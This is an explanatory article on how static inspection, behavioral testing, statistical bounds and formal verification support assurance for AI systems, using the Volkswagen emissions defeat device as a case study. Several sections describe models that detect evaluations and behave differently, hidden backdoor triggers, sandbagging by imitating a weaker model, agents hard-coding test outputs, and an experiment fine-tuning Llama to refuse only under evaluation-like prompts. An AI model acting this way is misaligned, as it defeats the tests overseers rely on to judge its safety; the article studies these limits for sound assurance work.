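# Static inspection and behavioral testing as sources of assurance for AI systems

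## What static inspection and behavioral testing examine

Static inspection and behavioral testing are two ways to gather evidence about whether an AI system is safe. Static inspection means drawing conclusions from the system's artifacts, which are anything an examiner can study without running the system, such as its files, training data and written specification. Behavioral testing means running the system on chosen inputs and judging what it outputs or does.

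Static inspection and behavioral testing both serve assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system has a stated property. Others need to be able to check the evidence because a developer's private conviction gives them no reason to trust the model. A developer can set out all the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Practitioners often use "assurance" more loosely. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which collects accounts from people who build such systems, applies the word to whatever gives them confidence in correctness, safety and expected behavior. One of them described relying on reference datasets and feedback loops.

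Showing that a flaw exists is much easier than showing that none does. A tester needs only one conversation to prove that a model will help someone build a weapon, and anyone with access can repeat that conversation. Proving that the model never will requires covering every conversation that anyone could have with it. Many of the claims that matter most for safety are absence claims, which state that a system lacks some property, such as a hidden objective or a backdoor (behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input).

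Governments have begun to ask for evidence about AI systems' hidden objectives and dangerous abilities. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a position paper that surveys 21 governance instruments, argues that the frameworks presume such evidence, while the methods in use observe only outputs. Inspection has the same asymmetry, though less uniformly. Searching a file for an exact string can establish that the string is absent, but searching for "anything suspicious" establishes much less.

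### The artifacts

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has many billions of them. Together with the code that runs them, they determine the model's output for any input, apart from the randomness in picking each word. In principle, an examiner could therefore use them to work out anything about what the model would do. The questions an examiner can answer easily are more basic, such as whether the model in service is the same one that the testers saw, or which parts of it changed between two versions.

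The configuration around the weights includes the system prompt, which is text the operator places ahead of every conversation, and settings such as which tools the model may use and which filters screen its output. An examiner can learn from these what the operator instructed the model to do and how much damage it could do if it misbehaved. A person can read most system prompts in a few minutes, but reading them does not show whether the model follows them.

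Inspecting the training data can help show what the model could have learned. A search might find private records, examples planted to install a backdoor, or the questions that testers later use to score the model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on software development, points out that a learned component's behavior depends on data that no test examines.

The specification is the developer's written account of how the system should behave. It is evidence of what the developer intended, and testers need it to tell whether an odd answer is a fault. According to the same paper, learned components have no complete specification, and for most inputs nobody knows the expected output in advance, which software engineers call the oracle problem.

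### The tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It measures how often a model succeeds at tasks of that type and lets people compare models. The score is not meaningful if the questions were in the model's training data. One practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* complained of this contamination, and another wanted evaluations to check for "cheating", such as an agent hard-coding a test's expected outputs instead of solving the problem.

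In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that bring out harmful behavior. One success shows that the model can go wrong in that way. If the search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on the effort, skill and access that went into it. In an automated audit, another AI model does the searching. It invents scenarios, plays the user over many turns and passes the transcripts on for grading, often by yet another model. This covers far more situations than human testers could and gives some idea of which kinds of bad behavior occur and how often. The grading model also has biases, which someone has to check.

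Monitoring in use observes the deployed system on real users' inputs, so no test designer has to guess them. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes testing of AI systems as continuous risk reduction, unlike testing of ordinary software, which it describes as verification. One reason it gives is that a supplier can change the underlying model's behavior by updating it after the tests are over. Another is that the worst failures raise no error message and look like correct answers. Monitoring can catch changes in behavior after an update, but it catches a harmful act only once the act has begun.

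### Why engineers can read code and not weights

Software engineers have long made a similar distinction between static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it, and testing, which runs the program on chosen inputs. Static analysis works because a person wrote the program in a language in which every instruction has a defined effect. If a line of code shuts a valve above 90 degrees, an engineer who reads it knows that the valve will shut at 91 degrees and at 400 without testing either temperature.

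Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, describes this in terms of operational semantics, the mathematical rules for how a program's state changes with each input and action. Engineers can sometimes use those rules to prove that a system stays safe on all inputs. A neural network is also an exact mathematical function, but nobody has a description that connects its billions of multiplications to a property such as honesty. A single weight has no meaning by itself, and no programmer chose it for a reason that a reader could recover. Researchers have proved narrower properties, for example that small, specified changes to an input leave the output unchanged, but Sifakis does not think that such results prove a whole system safe. Testing is therefore the main source of evidence.

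In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic statement of testing's limits: it can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, a complete test would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers could try only a sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases. Yet users needed every product to be right, because nobody knew in advance which few multiplications they would ask for.

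Taken literally, the remark is too strong, as Dijkstra knew. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has few enough inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. Language models have far too many possible inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^20 possible prompts of just four pieces.

Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. He wanted programmers to structure their programs so that they could demonstrate correctness by reasoning. Training gives weights no such structure, or at least none that anyone designed for a reader, so inspecting a model does not give an examiner the basis for demonstrating correctness that Dijkstra expected from inspecting a program.

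### Looking inside while the model runs

Activation analysis is a family of methods that fits neither static inspection nor behavioral testing. These methods involve reading or altering a model's activations, the intermediate numbers each layer computes, while the model runs on chosen inputs. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed from one input to the next, activations change with every word.

In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) divide the inspection of a model's internals into observation and intervention. A common tool for observation is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from a layer's activations. Researchers have used probes to find that language models encode the geographic location of cities in a form that a linear formula can extract. In an intervention, the researcher imposes a pattern of activations and watches how the output changes,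 to test whether that pattern influences behavior.

Reis and La Cava contrast these methods, which examine a model's inner workings, with behavioral ones. But when the claim is that something is absent, activation analysis shares a weakness of testing, because it can reveal only what the chosen inputs bring out. If a backdoor responds to one odd phrase and no input contains that phrase, the activations that go with the bad behavior may never occur. Examining all possible activation patterns under many conditions becomes vastly harder as models grow, and most of the methods detect only concepts the researcher already had in mind. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* recommends probes and activation patching (an intervention of the kind just described) as a remedy for the limits of behavioral evidence. These would add information about causes, but the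 auditor would still have to choose inputs.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, its summary of a paper it helped write, that good behavior gives stronger assurance when the auditor also understands the reasons behind it. A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness, would produce the same outputs in that test as one that behaves well in general.

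### Levels of access

The methods an outsider can use depend on what the developer shares. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into the levels below. Gradients, which appear in two of them, measure how a small change in an input or a weight would shift the output. Attackers use them to find inputs that cause failures. Fine-tuning means training the model further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

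| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Run test sets; attack by hand or with programs that need no internal information |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Also guide attacks with that information |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any procedure on the model indirectly, without copying its weights | Also use gradients, study internal mechanisms and fine-tune |
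| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and gradients | All of the above, and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Review data and methods; aim other tests better |

Outside-the-box access, which covers information such as training data and documents, is separate from access to the model, and an auditor can have either in full without the other. De facto white-box access matters in practice because it addresses developers' main concern, theft of the weights, while preserving almost everything an auditor needs.

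As of early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading company's system that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documents. They consider audits with only this access unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss, including backdoors. They also warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw, much as carmakers had already done with diesel engines.

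### The Volkswagen emissions software

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States. It submits test results and a written description of the emission controls, including every design element that can alter how those controls work. During the test, the car follows a published speed profile on a dynamometer, a rig that holds the car still while its wheels turn. The main American profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the profile is public, an independent laboratory can repeat the test, but a manufacturer also knows exactly what the test looks like.

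Volkswagen admitted in a plea agreement with the Department of Justice that its employees had used that knowledge to cheat on the emissions test. In 2006 supervisors realized they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers, so they had engineers write software that recognized the test and reduced the emission controls the rest of the time. Employees then described the control system to regulators in detail but left out the software, so a regulator who read the application closely would have found nothing wrong with it.

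Yacobucci (2015) reports in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a note for the US Congress, that standard testing also found no problem, either in the manufacturers' required tests of cars already on the road or in the EPA's own spot checks of a few dozen vehicles a year.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by testing cars on the road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly stayed within the limit,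 but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads. The two high emitters passed on the dynamometer, at 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometer against a limit of roughly 0.043. A scan of the cars' computers before the trip had found no fault codes.

Like the official tests, these were behavioral, but they ran under conditions that the software did not detect as a test. They proved that the cars polluted on the road but could not explain why, and Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three vehicles. For more than a year, Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations that ranged from driving patterns to technical faults. The California Air Resources Board ran more tests and asked more pointed questions, and regulators threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told the board that the cars treated emissions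 differently on the dynamometer. The company admitted to the device on September 3. The board's public announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, put the number of affected American cars at about 482,000.

How the device worked became public in detail through static inspection. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, examined the firmware, the software built into the engine's control unit, along with technical documents that circulate among car-tuning enthusiasts. They describe such a device as a monitor, which works out whether a test could be under way, joined to a part that modifies the engine's behavior. In Volkswagen's cars the monitor went by the name "acoustic condition". It switched on at engine start if air pressure and the temperatures of coolant, fuel and oil lay within set ranges, as they usually did. From then on it compared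 the distance driven, d, with the time elapsed, t. Later versions stored up to seven pairs of curves, and a test profile i remained possible as long as

d_lower,i(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ d_upper,i(t).

Once the car had gone outside each of the seven bands, the software treated the drive as normal driving and changed settings such as fuel injection and exhaust gas recirculation. This lowered the manufacturer's risk of being caught, because the car kept its emissions low until its movements no longer matched any known test. Some firmware from December 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which drivers don't turn during a dynamometer test.

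The researchers then wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searched firmware for this comparison of one distance with two curves. It flagged potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware images. Road tests could not have covered so many versions so quickly. The researchers chose static analysis partly because they could not easily run the firmware outside a car, and partly because they could examine each function in the code whether or not a test drive would have triggered it. But static analysis could not measure how much nitrogen oxide left the tailpipe, and the researchers began their search only after road tests and a confession had given them something to look for.

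The same paper also documents a device that CurveDiff was not built to find, because it used a timer and contained no curves. The researchers found it by hand in a Fiat 500X. The car began to clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often 1,600 seconds after engine start, which is about the length of a standard test.

Even so, analysts could read both devices because engineers had written them as code, with named variables and thresholds with units. If a carmaker had trained a neural network to run the engine, and rewarded it for low emissions on test cycles and for performance elsewhere, the network might have learned to distinguish test cycles from other driving without anyone writing a rule for it. Road measurements would have exposed that car just as well, but firmware analysis would have found no curves.

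## What a finite set of tests can prove

A run of tests with no failures puts an upper limit on how often a system fails. Suppose the system fails on each use with a fixed probability p, and a tester runs n independent tests without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. By the usual convention, the tester rules out every value of p that would make a clean run less likely than one in twenty. The largest value that survives satisfies

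(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. Statisticians round this to 3/n and call it the rule of three.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a trigger that appears in one test input per thousand. A tester needs 2,996 random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

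The 95% figure describes the method: if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one in twenty sets of tests would finish without a failure. The probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the limit also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the developer retrains the model to remove that failure, the result is a new system, and the old passes apply to it only if the retraining broke nothing else.

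The bound also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. False alarms also add work, since a grader that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would produce 300 of them in three million tests, and a person would have to check each one.

### Very high reliability

Engineers met this problem in aircraft and power stations long before anyone tested language models. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what failure-free running can show about such a target. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who starts with no opinion about what it is. If the system has already run for t₀ hours without failing, then

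P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. A program that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours therefore has even odds of running cleanly for another 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours must first watch the program run cleanly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

An observer with good reasons to trust a system can start with more confidence, but testing then adds little. Littlewood and Strigini considered what it would take to believe, after only 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In their example, an observer could reach that conclusion only by starting with a 46% belief that the system would last that long.

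In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reached the same result by starting from a failure probability and calculating how long testers would expect to wait for the first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is about 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

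Fixing faults as tests reveal them still leaves the rare ones, because the frequent ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Regulators responded in different ways. Aviation guidance of the time set no numerical targets for software errors and relied on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. Under British nuclear guidelines, designers could never assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so any further reduction in risk had to come from the rest of the plant. The later industrial standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, acknowledges that very high reliability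 is hard to demonstrate that way.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive only one input a day in service. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year wait falls to 1.3 years. They thought this was of little use for flight control, where inputs arrive ten times a second. It suits language models better, since a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel and can afford three million short tests. But the most popular models are used far more often than any aircraft. Showing that a model used a billion times a day fails less than once a day would take about three billion tests without a failure, each reliably graded.

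### What the bound assumes

The 3/n limit holds if the tests come from the same conditions as real use and the system does not react to being tested. Software engineers have long worried about the first condition. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that when they wrote, nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to the next.

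Srivastava calculates how bad the mismatch can get. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain a trigger, δ the larger share in real use, L the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, and m the number of random tests. The tester wants to estimate the average harm in use, and the model may be either safe or unsafe. For at least one of those two possibilities, any method of estimation has an expected error of at least

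(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose a trigger always causes a failure and appears in one test input per 100,000 but in a tenth of real uses. After 10,000 tests, the error in the estimated failure rate is still at least 2.3 percentage points, although the rule of three would have put the upper limit on that rate at 0.03%. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that is tested in hardly any snow but whose owner lives where it snows all winter.

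Adaptive testing, in which the tester chooses each input in light of earlier answers, doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava scatters the triggers over the possible inputs as if at random, so each choice has the same small chance ε of hitting one, and m choices have at most an mε chance of hitting any. Real weaknesses are rarely scattered like that, and a red-teamer who finds one can often find others near it. Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive testing helps in such cases.

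### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Counting passes and failures also discards information about near misses. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without wording designed to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

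Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this hidden variation to predict failures that have not yet happened. For each test query they estimate an elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Under fairly general conditions, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line at the high end when plotted on a logarithmic scale:

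log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest-scoring test queries and extend the line to find the score that only, for example, one query in 100,000 would exceed. A developer can then estimate the score of the worst query in a large deployment from a test set in which every query passed.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, their method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, though only on synthetic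 multiple-choice questions.

Estimating elicitation probabilities by brute force takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from that version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. It requires access to the weights and a grader that recognizes harm.

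The same researchers found that seemingly minor changes in wording greatly changed the estimates. Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for a close paraphrase it was 19%. A developer therefore needs to sample many phrasings as well as many answers.

Forecasting extracts more information from each test than the 3/n bound does, but it requires more assumptions. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They checked their forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set, and they did not study attackers who adapt. They also warn that a test set may be too small to show what the extreme end of the distribution looks like. A backdoor would be a hard case, because queries without the trigger might all score close to zero,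 and the ten highest scores would then not reveal that one phrase raises the probability to nearly 100%.

### Systems that react to being tested

Volkswagen's engine software violated the assumption that a system does not react to being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) works out how an AI system's ability to react to tests affects behavioral evidence.

In this framework, an evaluation regime E is a finite test protocol, and H_E is the set of interaction histories (sequences of inputs and responses) that the protocol can reach. A hypothesis θ specifies how the system would act in every possible history, including those that no test reaches. Each hypothesis has a policy π_θ(a | h, z), which gives the probability of response a after history h when the system also has information z about its situation. The system is evaluation-aware if its policy depends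 on z and z carries any information about whether a test is taking place. A system can meet this definition without having a concept of a test, by responding to any regularity that is more common in tests than in use, such as a formatting habit.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behavior only on the finite set H_E.
- The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on z.
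- Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, have policies that agree everywhere on H_E and disagree somewhere outside it.

It follows that no behavioral test within E can determine which of the two is true.

To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes out the probability of observing a particular history h, made up of inputs o₁, o₂, … and responses a₁, a₂, …:

P_θ(h) = ∫ P(z | E) ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z) dz.

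The term P(z | E) and the next-input probability P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) depend on the test protocol, not on the hypothesis. Only the policy could differ between θ and θ′, and by assumption it is the same on H_E. Every possible set of test results is therefore equally probable under both, so no rule for interpreting the results can tell θ from θ′ better than guessing.

The proof is short because the assumption that θ and θ′ agree on H_E already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem is still useful because it describes a case where more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish θ from θ′, whereas more clean tests always lower the 3/n bound. Whether real models come in such pairs is an empirical question.

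Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with two simulated agents that cross a 10-by-10 grid containing deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge. In use, only half the layouts have them. One agent always avoids the lava. The other follows the safe path when it sees enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 simulated episodes in each setting, they failed at these rates:

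| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only with guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The tests did not distinguish the agents, and the dangerous one did slightly better. But this example also violates the assumption that test conditions resemble real ones. If the designers had drawn ten layouts from real conditions, the dangerous agent would have had about a 0.1% chance of passing them all. An agent is harder to catch if it responds to something its testers don't know about or can't reproduce.

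In a small demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion weights, on roughly 1,500 examples. The model was trained to output a label meaning "refuse" when the system prompt indicated an evaluation and a label meaning "comply" when it indicated deployment. The demonstration involved no harmful content. The model chose the correct label every time on new user prompts paired with the original system prompts.

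Then Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts while keeping their meaning. The model produced a valid label in only 960 of 2,880 trials, and 959 of those labels were "refuse", whether the prompt described a test or real use. The model had learned to respond to particular wording and had no general ability to recognize tests. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can easily make a model's behavior depend on such wording. It gives no evidence that a model would develop this dependence without training examples that reward it.

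### What the theorem leaves standing

An evaluator could escape the theorem by making tests indistinguishable from use. Santos-Grueiro shows how close the match has to be. Let R be the setting, test or use, each with probability one half, and let I(Z; R) be the information that the system's cues give about it. The system's responses can depend on the setting only through those cues, so

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)),

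where V is the largest possible difference between the two settings in the probability of any type of response. If the cues carry no information, V is zero, the system behaves the same way in both settings, and the 3/n bound applies again.

Even a small leak weakens that guarantee considerably. With 0.01 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), a guess about the setting based on the cues would be right at most 57% of the time, yet failure rates could differ between tests and real use by up to 14 percentage points. Rare failures require even less information. A cue that appears in one real use per million, and never in a test, leaks almost nothing, but it could trigger a failure that no test will reveal. Researchers have to measure how much current models pick up about their setting.

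Tests remain informative even when a model can recognize them. A failed test is evidence of a flaw whether or not the model recognized the test. A pass rules out every hypothesis under which the model would have failed, including ordinary incompetence, careless training and any bad behavior the model doesn't hide. Santos-Grueiro denies that good behavior implies deception.

To infer from passed tests that a system is safe in general, an evaluator needs some further reason to think that a hidden switch is unlikely. One possible reason is that training favors simple behavior over conditional behavior. Santos-Grueiro replies that the Llama model learned its switch easily, but this is only partly convincing because the model's training data rewarded the switch directly. The evaluator is much like the observer in Littlewood and Strigini's example, whose final confidence came mostly from what they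 believed before the tests.

It is similarly hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from the principle that evaluators can judge only by distinctions they can perceive. A model that perceives at least as much as its evaluator can ignore the extra detail and answer as a weaker model would. A weaker model can't imitate a stronger one this way, because it must give the same answer to inputs it can't tell apart. Test results therefore give a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. If a model imitates a weaker one exactly, no behavioral evaluator can detect it, however hard the tester tries to draw the ability out. Mahran concludes that a safety case which relies on behavioral tests alone to show that an ability is absent must assume that the model cooperated. The theory leaves open whether a given model could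 compute such an imitation.

Better-designed tests can still distinguish systems that get the same simple score. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing agents, recommends examining the steps an agent takes as well as its success rate, because two agents can succeed equally often but make decisions in very different ways.

A handful of tests can sometimes settle a question. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that watches a video of a falling droplet and reports its speed. The right answer depends on how far the droplet moves in pixels, the scale on a ruler in the picture and the frame rate. Suppose the model's answer is a constant times the product of these three inputs, each raised to some power, where a power of zero means the model ignores that input. If a tester multiplies the inputs by known factors, the logarithm of the ratio between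 the new answer and the old one gives a linear equation in the three powers. Three tests that give independent equations therefore determine all three powers.

Relabeling the ruler alone can't distinguish a model that tracks the droplet but ignores the scale from one that always reports the same number. Relabeling it by a larger factor doesn't help, because neither model's answer depends on the labels. The tester has to change something else, such as the stated frame rate.

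This guarantee depends on the answer having that mathematical form. Khanbayov and colleagues tried the method on three vision-language models and could not distinguish any of them from the same model told to ignore the video. They ran all three kinds of change on only one model. For that model, two relabelings of the ruler implied powers with opposite signs, so no formula of the assumed form fitted its answers. A model with a hidden switch wouldn't fit either, because its response to a change in one input would depend on whether the cue was present.

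## What full access to the weights can prove

Testers can only sample a model's inputs, but an examiner who holds the weights can sometimes prove that a property is true for every input in a region. This is called formal verification. The examiner writes constraints that define the region and the acceptable outputs. A program called a verifier then works through the network layer by layer, using bounds on the numbers that enter each layer to calculate bounds on the numbers that leave it. If the bounds on the final layer allow only acceptable outputs, the property holds throughout the region. Otherwise the verifier looks for a counterexample (an input in the region with an unacceptable output), or tightens the bounds and tries again.

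### A network with two neurons

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the examiner wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Each one receives a number between −1 and 1 and so produces a number between 0 and 1, which puts y between 0 and 2. That range is too loose to prove the property because it allows for both neurons producing 1 at the same time. This can't happen, since one produces 1 only when x = 1 and the other only when x = −1.

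Splitting the region at x = 0 solves the problem, because two short calculations then cover all of its infinitely many inputs. If x is at least 0, the second neuron produces 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first neuron produces 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The verifier can also keep track of how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so

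y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x terms cancel, which gives the exact maximum without any splitting. The best current verifiers combine the two methods by passing straight-line bounds through the whole network and splitting where the bounds are too loose.

### Why larger networks are hard

Each ReLU is either on or off. For any one combination of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can check quickly. But n neurons have up to 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons.

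Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding exactly whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof translates logic puzzles into networks. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list. The network has one input per variable and small groups of ReLUs that check each condition, and its output can reach a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

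This result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier. Katz and colleagues found that their method could often ignore most of the ReLUs. They applied it to 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and recommends either a turn or "clear of conflict". The researchers proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when the second aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead, and flying toward the first at 960 feet per second or more, while the first is flying at 980 feet per second or more.

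### What current verifiers can do

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The entrants voted on which sets of problems to include, so this success rate is weak evidence about networks in general.

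Most of the networks had between a few thousand and a few million weights, although the largest that entrants attempted had 138 million. A typical property is that an image classifier gives the same label when every pixel changes slightly. Others are that a controller keeps a machine within safe limits, or that predictions for a power grid respect the grid's physical constraints. Two of the networks were vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but the people who proposed them had shrunk them to two or three layers and roughly 70,000 weights.

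Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the proofs still cover only some inputs. One competition network classified small photographs into ten categories. Its developers had trained it to tolerate changes to each pixel value of up to 8/255 of the full range. It labeled 57% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and stable for 35%. For changes of up to 2/255, the corresponding figures for a similar network were 84% and 66%.

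A counterexample is easier to check than a claim that none exists, because anyone can confirm it by running the network. The claim that none exists depends on the verifier having no bugs, and eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also don't account for the rounding that computers do when they run a network. The organizers hope eventually to require each tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

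### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

General-purpose verifiers work without any explanation of what a network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks, can sometimes provide one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) used such explanations to prove how accurate some very small transformers were at outputting the largest number in a list.

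There are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all of them would prove how accurate it is, but would be slow. If an analyst has worked out that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies it, a proof can check the attention for pairs of numbers and the copying for each number by itself, without going through every list. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding allowed shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound on accuracy could be used to measure how faithfully the explanation described the model.

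*Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on how to judge such explanations, treats this as the method's main use. It also cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because a program computes it from the weights. A bad explanation only makes the bound looser or the computation longer.

The method is far from supporting claims about real language models. The transformers had one layer and lacked components that large models have. No explanation accounts for every weight exactly, so a proof has to assume that the unexplained part causes the largest possible error at every step. These errors accumulate until the bound is nearly useless. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical behavior instead, which would give up the guarantee. A bound on average accuracy also does little to show that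 a behavior is absent. A proof that a model is right on 99.9% of inputs still allows for a backdoor in the remaining 0.1%.

### The specification gap

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Engineers could state the collision-avoidance property in feet and feet per second, but nobody has an agreed formal statement of "does not deceive". Such a statement would have to specify which conversations the property covers and which replies violate it. Whether a reply deceives depends on what is true, what information the model has, and what the reader will conclude, and the text of the conversation alone doesn't settle these. For example, a reply can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, and a story that the user asked for can contain false sentences without deceiving the user.

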